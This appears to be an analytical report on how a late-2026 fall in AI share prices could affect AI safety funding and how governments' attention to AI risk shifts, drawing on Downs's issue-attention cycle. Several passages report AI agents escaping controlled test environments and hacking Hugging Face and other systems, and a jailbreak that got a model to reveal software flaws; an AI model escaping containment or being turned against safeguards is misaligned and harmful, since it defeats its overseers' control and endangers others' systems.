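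Investors had turned cautious before the worst week. Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers, who manage $461 billion in total. *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026) reports that their "net overweight" in technology shares fell from 37% in October to 12% in November. This is the percentage of managers holding more technology than their benchmark minus the percentage holding less, so the drop doesn't mean they sold two-thirds of their technology shares. A record 38% thought companies were investing too much, and 52% expected at least one of the giant cloud companies to announce a cut in investment within six months. The managers answered between 6 and 12 November, according to *美银全球基金经理调查* (Eastmoney, 2026), so the survey can't show how they reacted to the 10% fall.

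### Causes other than doubts about AI

Interest rates were one cause. Yields on ten-year American government bonds were near 5%, and on 19 November market prices implied a 94% chance of another rate rise in December, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends sharply lower* (2026). Higher rates lower the value of distant profits, which are mostly what investors in AI companies are paying for. If an investor wants a return of 8% a year, a $100 profit expected in 20 years is worth $21.45 to her today. If she wants 9%, it is worth $17.84, or 17% less. A $100 profit due next year would lose only about 1% of its value.

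Debt made the companies more exposed to those rates. Croucher cites a European Central Bank review which found that most of the giant American cloud companies spent more on AI in 2026 than the cash their operations generated. They borrowed to fill the gap, partly in ways that don't appear on their balance sheets. The industry used to fund its growth from profits, but it now depends on lenders staying confident.

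Nvidia's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year, to $115.8 billion, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November amid a personal scandal, and its shares fell 23% in the week of the crash. The board reinstated Huang on 23 November. Dow Jones' *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) reports that investors also worried that Nvidia would stop financing the cloud start-ups that buy its chips.

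Some of the later selling looks more like disappointment with AI products. On 4 December the Nasdaq fell another 2.37%. OpenAI's revenue had stayed at about $50 billion a year for two months, nearly 20% below its target, after a muted response to its latest model (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026)). Bond yields fell that day, which should have helped technology shares, so interest rates are a poor explanation for the drop.

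Anthropic's shares, by contrast, rose 15.86% on 30 November, when the Nasdaq gained 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026) puts them at about $113 on the morning of 2 December, which is 36% above the offer price. "AI shares" is therefore too broad a category for asking what happens to safety funding, because donors with Anthropic shares and donors with Nvidia shares had very different returns in November.

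### How a fall in shares reaches a grant

Suppose a donor has $100 million, 80% of it in AI shares, and gives away 5% of her wealth each year. If the shares lose 40% of their value, her wealth falls to $68 million. Her annual giving then falls by 32%, from $5 million to $3.4 million, even though she is as worried about AI as before.

Earlier promises make the cut smaller, but new applicants bear all of it. If she has already committed $4 million of next year's money, she will give $4 million, only 20% less than planned, and the new applicants who would have shared the remaining $1 million will get nothing. An established laboratory might be barely affected by the crash, while somebody trying to start a new one finds no money. Something similar happened in the AI winter of the late 1980s, when the shortage of grants mainly hurt doctoral students and young researchers.

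The cut can also arrive late. Some foundations base their giving on their average wealth over several years, so that one bad year doesn't upset their plans. With a three-year average, and ignoring the money she gives away, the donor's budget would change like this:

| | Before the fall | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of current wealth | $5.0m | $3.4m | $3.4m | $3.4m |
| 5% of three-year average | $5.0m | $4.5m | $3.9m | $3.4m |

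Anyone who checked after a year would see a cut of about 11% and might conclude that the crash had done little damage.

Real donors may not give a fixed percentage. In a survey of wealthy Americans with private foundations or similar giving accounts, about 93% expected to maintain or increase their giving in 2026 despite unsettled markets, according to InvestmentNews' *Wealthy donors stay the course on giving* (2026). But they answered early in the year, before the fall, and their actual giving may differ. Most of them also presumably don't have 80% of their money in one industry.

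### FTX

The clearest case of a financial bust cutting safety grants came from outside AI. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. He had been a leading backer of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which donations do the most good and has long supported AI safety. FTX's charitable foundation made grants through its Future Fund. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that some charities never received promised grants they had counted on, and others had to return money. Other funders only partly filled the gap, according to EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders*.

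OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX went bankrupt, so safety researchers lost the money just as the public became interested in their subject. The bankruptcy shows that a bust unrelated to disappointment with AI can destroy safety funding, but it is weak evidence about what an AI slump would do to that funding.

It was also a worse kind of loss than a fall in share prices. Jeff Kaufman, who works in biosecurity and writes about giving, told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations of Anthropic shares if the market collapsed, because the employees had earned the shares legitimately. A charity that had already sold its donated shares would keep the cash.

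Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Avoiding that is easier for a single charity than for a whole field. According to the latest estimates, more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2026 comes from one grant-maker.

### What the grant-makers have spent

That grant-maker is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly gives away the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) until 2026. The OpenAI Foundation is the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises rich donors on where to give.

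| Funder | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $46m | $168m | $351m | Over $1bn |
| SFF, all causes | $33m | $41m | $35m | $64m |
| OpenAI Foundation | | | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | | | $60m | $200m |

Coefficient Giving's figures from 2024 on come from its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Its 2023 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, which may count a slightly different set of grants. The other figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) by Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, which warns that many of its figures are best guesses. The bulletin's full list totals roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but these totals count some money twice, when one funder gives through another.

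Donors' growing wealth alone doesn't seem to explain the growth in Coefficient Giving's safety grants. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, those grants more than doubled in 2025, while its giving to all causes rose by a little over half. If its donors had merely become richer and divided their money as before, the two would have grown at about the same rate. The growth didn't follow the public mood either, since it came in a year when many forecasters moved their dates for human-level AI later and the GPT-5 launch convinced some commentators that progress had stalled.

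Coefficient Giving's funding made a much larger jump in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. One reason it gives is that many experts, including the head of its AI safety grants, now think AI capable of transforming society could arrive within a few years. This sense of urgency seems to be the main driver, but it isn't independent of the boom, because growth in AI companies' revenue was one of the things that changed Coefficient Giving's mind. A funder who treats fast revenue growth as evidence that powerful AI is near should treat OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn as weak evidence against it.

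The second reason is that Coefficient Giving expects many new donors and wants organisations to be ready to use their money. This ties its budget indirectly to AI share prices. Kaufman argued in December 2025 that if a charity will receive a lot of money next year, a dollar given today is worth more because the charity can use it to prepare. By the same argument, if a crash means that money won't come, today's donors have more reason to save some of theirs, even if they own no AI shares.

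SFF's funding fits neither explanation well. Its total fell by about 15% in 2025, when both AI shares and Coefficient Giving's grants were rising. It nearly doubled in 2026, only because Moskovitz joined as a second funder. Of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main round, Tallinn is paying $34 million, about what SFF gave in total the year before. Tallinn's decision about how much to give each year explains this record better than the market does.

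The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends directly on OpenAI's value, but the foundation spends so little of it that the share price hardly limits its spending yet. PierreChuzeville (2026) values the foundation's assets at $221.5 billion in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, a scenario model posted on a forum. Manifund estimates the foundation's 2026 grants at $250 million, or about 0.1% of those assets. If the stake lost 40% of its value, the same grants would take about 0.2%. In June the foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which covers biological and cyber risks as well as the safety of AI models. By 1 November it still hadn't published a list of those grants, and it had publicly named only three people working on the programme. Staff seem to limit its spending more than money does. Coefficient Giving, which employs far more people, also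 calls staff time its main constraint.

These totals are weak evidence on whether safety funding follows AI share prices or a sense of urgency. From January to October 2026, AI shares rose, forecast timelines got shorter and grants grew, so any of the three will seem to explain the others. In November, however, METR's report on faster research at Anthropic made many people more worried while most AI shares fell, so grants made after that month should be much more informative.

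### The money still held in shares

Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company. In early 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer put the pledge at $37.8 billion. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) values it at $112 billion at the offer price. At the price on 2 December it would be worth about $152 billion, roughly four times the early-2026 estimate, although the founders still pledged the same percentage of their shares. A 40% fall from the offer price would leave $67 billion, still well above that estimate.

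Most of this money won't go to AI safety. The founders and employees also care about global health, animal welfare and politics. Anthropic plans to put another 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches employees' share donations with more shares. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their holdings until spring 2027, so the share price then matters more for their giving than the price in November.

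PierreChuzeville's model estimates how much of the wealth of Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation will reach safety research. It does this by estimating how much they could turn into cash, how much they would pay out each year, and what share would go to safety. In the central case, safety funding jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028. But PierreChuzeville assumes that safety organisations could spend only $0.92 billion of the 2028 amount effectively, because they need time to hire and train people.

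On those numbers, a crash in 2028 would do little harm. Even if donors' shares lost 85% of their value and giving fell in proportion, there would still be about $1 billion, more than the field could use. In the model, safety organisations can spend the full $6.84 billion by 2033, and from then on a fall in share prices would mean less research.

The assumed limit of $0.92 billion looks too low, though, because Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than that in 2026. Its definition of safety work is broader than the model's, and committing money isn't the same as spending it, but the field is clearly growing faster than the model allows. That leaves less slack, so a crash would hurt sooner. PierreChuzeville also points out that the two sources of money are correlated, since both depend on what investors will pay for leading AI companies. A charity with two big donors instead of one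 therefore has little protection if both lose their money at the same time.

Dependence on AI shares could also influence which safety work gets done. An organisation whose income rises with Anthropic's share price has a reason to want that price to rise. Transformer quotes a forum commenter who expected donors from the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them", and says groups that campaign to pause AI are unlikely to see much of the money. METR refuses donations from AI companies and their executives. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving by default keeps no stake in the for-profit AI companies it invests in and passes the shares to a malaria charity. Such rules protect independence and also make a budget less sensitive to AI share prices.

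### Companies' safety teams

AI companies do a great deal of safety research, but there don't seem to be yearly totals of what they spend on it to compare with the grant-makers' figures. Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count, because some work, such as training a model to follow instructions reliably, makes the model both safer and easier to sell.

In the best-known public commitment, OpenAI promised in July 2023 to give a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team studying how to control AI much more capable than people. The company dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, wrote as he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. AI investment was booming at the time, so a boom doesn't guarantee that safety teams get enough computing power. Safety researchers have to compete for chips with colleagues working on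 the next product, which a boom makes more valuable.

A bust would put pressure on them in another way. Anthropic has spending commitments of $900.9 billion, about half of which fall due over the next five years, or roughly $90 billion a year. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion. It reported a net loss of $104 billion for the same period, but that overstates the cash it used because it includes a non-cash charge connected with its charitable giving (Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*). The company received about $118 billion from its share sales in November, enough to cover about 16 months of those commitments without any revenue.

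If an AI company under contract to pay for chips couldn't raise more money and its revenue stopped growing, it would first have to cut spending it hadn't committed to, including salaries. Safety research with no product attached would be an obvious candidate. But safety teams might get more computing power, because the company would be paying for the chips whether or not customers used them, and could lend idle ones to those teams at little extra cost. It is unclear which effect would be larger, since no leading AI company has yet been through a long slump.

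### Government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute grew out of a task force that the government funded with £100 million in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. The timing suggests that a sense of urgency about AI prompted the funding. Share prices should affect government institutes less than safety work funded from any other source, because governments pay for them out of taxes and usually set their budgets at least a year ahead. A deep recession would reduce tax revenue, but only 3% of the fund managers in Bank of America's survey expected one, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). Ministers can change what an institute works on much faster than a fall in the market can reduce its size.

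Not all of the institute's money comes from the government, however. Its Alignment Project is a fund of more than £27 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend, and its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Manifund found no figures for how much each had contributed. If the companies supplied most of the money, a government programme could shrink because AI companies were short of cash. The fund is also modest by philanthropic standards. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for a single new organisation, Resolution, led by the institute's former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving.

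### Evidence from after the fall

None of the safety funding totals above covers the period after 20 November. Manifund last updated its list on 1 November, and Coefficient Giving described its plans in September. Almost everything known about the weeks since 20 November concerns share prices or people's expectations. Pollard found charities that were preparing for a windfall but not counting on one, and sceptics who doubted that much money would be left to give away.

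An early clue may come from Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which several donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz, decide on grants together. It expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round, which donors seem to have settled before November. The second round closes in mid-December. A smaller total in that round would be only weak evidence that a crash had reduced funding, because a first round also attracts applicants who have been waiting for months.

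A better test would compare funders who depend on AI shares with funders who don't, such as the Astralis Foundation, which takes no money from major AI companies or their employees and planned to give about $100 million in 2026. Suppose that in 2027 funders with large AI holdings cut their safety grants by 30% and funders without them cut by 5%. Lower concern about AI might explain the 5 points common to both groups, and share prices would probably explain the other 25. If both groups cut by 30%, a change of opinion would be the more likely cause. If neither group cut its grants, the fall in November would have had little effect on safety funding, at least in its first year.

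### Would a downturn make AI safer?

The argument that a downturn would help safety is that it would slow AI development, which needs a great deal of money. Forecasts cited by the European Central Bank put the biggest American technology companies' total investment at about $5.5 trillion by 2030. If lenders refused to finance that, companies would build fewer data centres and train their largest models later, and researchers and lawmakers would have more time to prepare.

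Safety money might also buy more in a slump. Christopher Wood, a strategist at the investment bank Jefferies, told Dow Jones that if the most speculative buyers of computing power disappeared, prices would fall for everyone else. If the price fell by 30%, a safety laboratory that spends half of its $10 million budget on computing power could lose $1.5 million, or 15% of its funding, without doing less research. Coefficient Giving has been paying for higher salaries so that its grantees can compete for staff, and a slump would make that competition easier. Computing prices hadn't fallen by late November, though. Paul O'Brien, a trustee of Wyoming's public pension fund, told Institutional Investor that rents were rising even for old chips.

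People who think a downturn would do harm expect safety budgets to shrink faster than development slows. They also fear that officials and the public will treat a crash as proof that AI was all hype and stop worrying about it. And a company missing its revenue targets has a stronger reason to release a model before finishing its tests.

A slump wouldn't remove the chips that companies have already installed. After the telecoms crash around 2000, many network builders went bankrupt, but their cables stayed in the ground and demand eventually caught up with capacity. Chips wear out and become obsolete much faster than cables, but buyers who got them cheaply could still train models on them for a few years. AI progress might therefore slow during a slump and then catch up suddenly, after safety research groups had already lost staff.

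The net effect depends largely on whether a crash slows AI development more than it slows safety work. Suppose dangerous AI is four years away and the world spends $1 billion a year on safety, for a total of $4 billion. A crash cuts safety spending by 32%, as in the donor example, and delays dangerous AI by a year. The world then spends $0.68 billion a year for five years, or $3.4 billion, and is less prepared than it would have been without the crash. The delay would have to be about 1.9 years for the total to reach $4 billion. If safety spending falls by a fraction *c*, the time remaining has to grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − *c*) to keep total spending the same.

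Counting only dollars misses some of the value of extra time, because parliaments need years to pass laws however much anyone spends, and some research has to wait for earlier results. If those are the main obstacles, even a fairly short delay would help. The loss of money matters more if the main obstacle is a shortage of trained people, because researchers who leave the field in a slump may not come back.

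The fall in November hadn't produced the delay that optimists hope for. Wood saw no compelling evidence that the building boom had passed its peak, and METR had just found that AI research at Anthropic was speeding up. In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (2026), the investor David Cahn thought capabilities were "jumping upwards" even as the market crashed. He did expect a longer slump to hit AI start-ups hard, because they spend nearly all their money on computing power and can't survive by laying off staff the way software companies did in 2022. Large companies with cash in hand, which are building the most capable models, would be much less affected. A slump could therefore bankrupt many AI companies but barely delay the systems that safety researchers worry about most.

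## What moves governments' attention to AI risk

Governments have mostly paid more attention to AI risk after seeing what a new model could do, or after something went wrong. The biggest drop in attention followed an election. Disappointing products seem to have mattered much less. The United States began retreating from AI safety policy more than six months before the GPT-5 launch, so that launch can't have started the retreat.

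### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that the American public's interest in a domestic problem usually goes through five stages.

1. Pre-problem: the problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but most people haven't noticed.
2. Alarmed discovery: a dramatic event makes people notice, and they feel confident that the government can soon solve the problem.
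3. Realising the cost: people learn that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Decline: people become discouraged, frightened or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. Post-problem: interest stays low, with occasional revivals. Agencies and programmes from the second stage usually survive.

*Issue-attention cycle* (2018), a blog post that reprints much of the essay, compares this sequence to Gartner's hype cycle. But Gartner has people losing interest in a technology because it doesn't deliver, while Downs has them losing interest in a problem because solving it would mean giving up too much. A government could therefore stop worrying about AI risk even while AI products were doing well, perhaps because it feared that safety rules would let China take the lead.

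Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the issue-attention cycle if most people didn't suffer from it, if a majority or a powerful minority benefited from its causes, and if it wasn't exciting to watch. In 2023 the risk of an AI catastrophe met the first two conditions, since no catastrophe had happened and many people liked using AI. His theory would predict a burst of interest after ChatGPT, then a decline that left some new agencies behind. Poverty and pollution, the problems Downs had in mind, change fairly slowly, but AI capability can grow many times over while nobody is paying attention, so the risk may be much larger when interest returns.

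Downs relied on his impressions. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested his idea by counting the 2,071 times the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation between 1933 and 1982. In nearly every policy area, these changes had a clear peak decade, during or just after the peak of public concern. In areas whose peak fell in the middle of the period, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

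That average compares periods of unequal length, because the first "decade" in the data lasts less than seven years and the last more than twelve. Welfare policy still fits the pattern after correcting for this. It had about one change a year before 1960, 3.5 a year in the 1960s and two a year from 1970 to mid-1982. The rate therefore nearly doubled from before the peak to after it, while changes in all areas outside defence rose by only about 15%. This is an imperfect measure of attention, because governments can reorganise an agency without changing its policy. But it supports Downs's claim that interest doesn't fall all the way back to its earlier level.

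### The claim that disappointment makes officials relax

In August 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper asked what would happen to AI safety if AI turned out to be "a bit of a bust". She expected a large effect on people's attitudes, because she thought many people took "AI safety" to mean the belief that superintelligent systems would arrive within a few years. If none arrived, those people would conclude that nobody had needed AI safety.

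Piper's own case for safety didn't depend on when powerful AI would arrive. She saw no reason to think AI could never reason as well as people, and much faster. Such systems would be worth a lot of money, so thousands of people would keep trying to build them, and nobody knew how to supervise them once they could act on their own. She thought people should be glad of the extra time if a company tried to build a dangerous system and failed.

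A disappointing model can still be a good reason to change some plans. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance of a dangerous system within two years, then lowers that to 5% after a weak new model comes out. She could reasonably spend less on emergency planning for those two years, but she would have much less reason to drop a law that takes four years to pass.

Transformer raised the same worry about GPT-5 a week after its launch. It expected policymakers to accept the popular story that AI was slowing down, and so to see preparing for powerful AI as less urgent. In May 2023, Sam Altman had told Congress that releasing better models step by step gave people and institutions time to adjust. If officials learn about AI from products in this way, a badly handled launch can mislead them.

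### ChatGPT and the Bletchley summit

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. In November 2023 the British government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. President Biden had just ordered AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government, and his administration announced a US AI Safety Institute the week of the summit.

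ChatGPT had demonstrated AI's capabilities before all of this, but that may not have been enough by itself. GPT-3 impressed researchers in 2020 but drew no comparable response from governments, probably because few officials had used it. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives also signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The summit could have followed from what officials saw in ChatGPT, what experts told them about it, or both.

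### The American retreat of 2025

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later, he signed an order that effectively ended the testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

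GPT-5 came out that August, after all of these steps, so disappointment with it can't explain them. Reports of a scaling wall did appear in November 2024, two months before the inauguration, but the Republican Party's platform had already promised in July to repeal Biden's order. And Vance spoke in Paris only two weeks after DeepSeek's R1 had astonished investors.

The election is therefore the clearest cause of the retreat, though beliefs about hype also played a part. According to Platformer, many Trump officials thought that people greatly exaggerated what AI could do. One of them, David Sacks, complained of a "doomer industrial complex" that used fear to obtain rules favouring the biggest companies. Piper had predicted roughly this opinion, but these officials didn't need a disappointing product to convince them.

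Vance's speech also fits Downs's third stage, because he argued from the economic cost of regulation, warning that too much of it could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Still, the timing of the change is easier to explain by the handover of power than by the public slowly learning what safety would cost.

Renaming the institute was a milder step than closing it. Peters and Hogwood distinguish replacing an organisation with a similar one from abolishing it, because the replacement usually keeps staff, clients and a claim on the government's time. CAISI, the renamed institute, could still test models, and the administration turned to it less than a year after the change.

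### What officials did after GPT-5

Soon after the GPT-5 launch, Sacks said the world might be in a "best case scenario for AI", with the leading models scoring close together on tests. In Transformer's view, the launch had given him a false sense of security. Of the official statements covered here, Sacks's comes closest to what Piper predicted.

But Sacks had opposed AI regulation before GPT-5, and he opposed it just as firmly a year later, when models were far more capable. In August 2026 he said that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers. He argued that it would make companies queue for approval and handicap the United States against China (Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). So GPT-5 probably gave him another argument for an opinion he already held.

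Other politicians kept working on AI. Within days of Sacks's remarks, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into Meta because Reuters had found an internal policy that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Later that year, California passed SB 53, a bill on the most advanced AI models that a technology trade group had urged the governor to oppose. The bill was already well advanced in August, so its passage doesn't prove that GPT-5 had no effect, but legislators would have had little reason to finish it if they had just decided that advanced AI was nothing to worry about.

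It is harder to rule out that GPT-5's launch delayed action the government would otherwise have taken. The federal government did little about AI safety in the months after the launch, but it had been cutting back before then and was already doing so little that a further loss of interest would have been hard to see.

### Mythos and Fable

The White House changed course in spring 2026 because of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had previewed to about 50 companies. Mythos was so good at finding ways to break into software that officials considered it a threat to national security. They opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access to about 120 companies and began discussing a formal government review of new models before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to their models for review. Platformer notes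 that this closely resembled the policy Trump had revoked.

Staff at the National Security Agency used Mythos, which Anthropic hadn't released to the public, to look for flaws in Microsoft's software. A government that runs its own tests has much less need to judge progress from product launches, so a botched launch is less likely to mislead it. The administration also had a political reason to change, since opposition to data centres was setting it against its own voters.

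Cameron's (2026) *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* reports that on 2 June Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government assess their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reconstructs how, later that month, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its new model, Fable.

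1. The Commerce Department and CAISI tested Fable before its release and didn't tell Anthropic to hold it back.
2. Researchers at Amazon then got Fable to reveal flaws in some software. An independent security expert thought this wasn't serious.
3. Amazon's chief executive mentioned the finding in a call with officials, who were alarmed.
4. The government reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable and Mythos from all users.
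5. Anthropic objected. Trump then approved export controls on the model, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said this meant the company couldn't keep it available.

The trigger was a reported "jailbreak", a possible way round a model's safeguards. But officials were already annoyed that Anthropic had given a South Korean company access to Mythos without telling them. The administration was also trying to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company wouldn't let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the reaction was fear of the model and how much was anger at Anthropic. Officials thought the model could do too much, so the reaction was not caused by disappointment with it.

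### Incidents, warnings and bills in autumn 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that by September members of both parties were proposing laws because they feared developers were losing control of their models. People close to one set of Senate talks said the main motive for their bill was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher.

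A resignation can be evidence of AI risk even though it is neither a test result nor an accident, because people inside a company see things that outsiders don't. But insiders' warnings also get attention because they are dramatic. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport describes a "tsunami of media attention" after several Anthropic employees wrote online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people. He thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI can't build superintelligent AI. Even people who disagree with him should ask what new facts such a warning contains.

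Attention in Congress grew faster than agreement. Dozens of AI bills were before Congress, though some were meant to help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on theirs, in what *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) called a rare moment of cooperation. On the same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive because Trump still opposed regulation. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged that the chance to act before the November elections was essentially gone.

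On 29 September the White House settled for a promise from six companies, which signed a one-page accord calling for outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump described the accord as "morally binding". Amodei signed but called it only "a start".

That day Trump also signed the order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" (The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026)). Anyone who measures attention by counting the phrase "artificial intelligence" in federal documents will now see a sudden drop, even if officials discuss the subject as much as before.

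CAISI changed its name again, to CAISSI. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about its independence. An agency can thus survive a loss of interest, as Downs expected, but lose some independence when interest returns.

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, calls AI a newly prominent issue in the campaign, with candidates of both parties talking about jobs, electricity bills and children's safety. These issues directly affect far more people than the risk of a catastrophe does, so on Downs's theory attention to them should fade more slowly. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91%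 of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, but that figure doesn't show how strongly they want them or whether the issue would decide their vote.

By early December, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test models | What sets it apart |
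|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Companies would need approval before releasing a model |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | It sets no binding federal safety standards |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. By contrast, in June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who is also behind the FRONTIER Act, published a draft that would have overridden state laws on AI for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The hacking incidents happened between the two dates, but so did the election, which gave Democrats less need to compromise with Republicans who wanted a single national rule.

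European officials also responded to the incidents. The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to formally investigate both companies, which had disclosed that their AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The inquiries depended on the EU's AI Act, which was passed two years before the incidents. The Commission had been able to enforce it against makers of general-purpose models only since that August.

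### Sorting the causes

| Change in attention | What came shortly before | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Capability |
| End of US testing rules, January 2025 | Trump's inauguration | Election |
| Vance's speech and the renamed institute, February to June 2025 | Trump's inauguration | Election |
| Sacks's "best case scenario", August 2025 | GPT-5 launch | Disappointment |
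| US turn towards reviewing models, spring 2026 | Mythos | Capability |
| Fable restrictions, June 2026 | A reported jailbreak | Incident |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Hacking by AI agents | Incident |
| European inquiries, October to December 2026 | Hacking by AI agents | Incident |
| Bills in Congress, December 2026 | Hacking by AI agents and the midterms | Incident and election |

Only one change followed a disappointment, and it was a remark by someone who already held that view, with no new policy attached.

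The table may overstate the importance of capability, though, because impressive models appear much more often than disappointing ones. Suppose impressive demonstrations arrive at random about once a month, and disappointing launches about once every six months. The chance of at least one demonstration in the 30 days before any given date is about 63% (1 − *e*^−1), and the chance of at least one disappointment is about 15% (1 − *e*^−1/6). Even if governments ignored both, about four times as many policy changes would follow a demonstration within 30 days as would follow a disappointment.

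Officials' actions and statements are better evidence of what moved them than the order of events. The White House objected specifically to wider access to Mythos, and Senate negotiators reportedly said the resignation motivated them. Before Trump took office, his party had promised to repeal Biden's order. Apart from Sacks's remark, no official in this record cited a disappointing product as a reason to do less.

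### After the fall in AI shares

Attention to AI risk hadn't visibly dropped two weeks after the steep fall in AI shares on 20 November 2026. The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act both appeared in the first week of December. Hashim and colleagues also report that the SI Force, a White House body, had given AI developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Congress questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang at several angry hearings, but these mainly concerned his personal conduct and chips that reached China, so they shouldn't count as attention to AI safety.

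Two weeks is too short for a proper test. Staff spend months drafting a bill, so work on the early December bills must have begun before the crash. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and METR's report that Anthropic's research was speeding up also gave officials new reasons to pay attention in November, just as investors were selling. Hearings in 2027 won't easily settle the question either. WilmerHale expects the new Democratic majorities to investigate AI companies more, and they would probably do so in a rising market too. Countries without a recent change of government would give a cleaner comparison.

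A longer slump could also change which AI risks politicians discuss. In June Senators Elizabeth Warren and Blumenthal introduced the AI Bubble Transparency Act, a bill to collect data on how much banks and other institutions have at stake in AI. If AI companies began to default on their loans, legislators might spend more time on financial risk and less on model safety, even if none of them thought AI had become less dangerous.

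### The cost of waiting for a shock

Governments that wait for a shock often have to make up the rules as they go. When the White House asked Anthropic not to extend access to Mythos, it had no stated threshold for when a model was too dangerous and no specific legal power to stop the company, which could in theory have refused. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, who called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Critics feared that officials would use such a loose system against models with political leanings they disliked.

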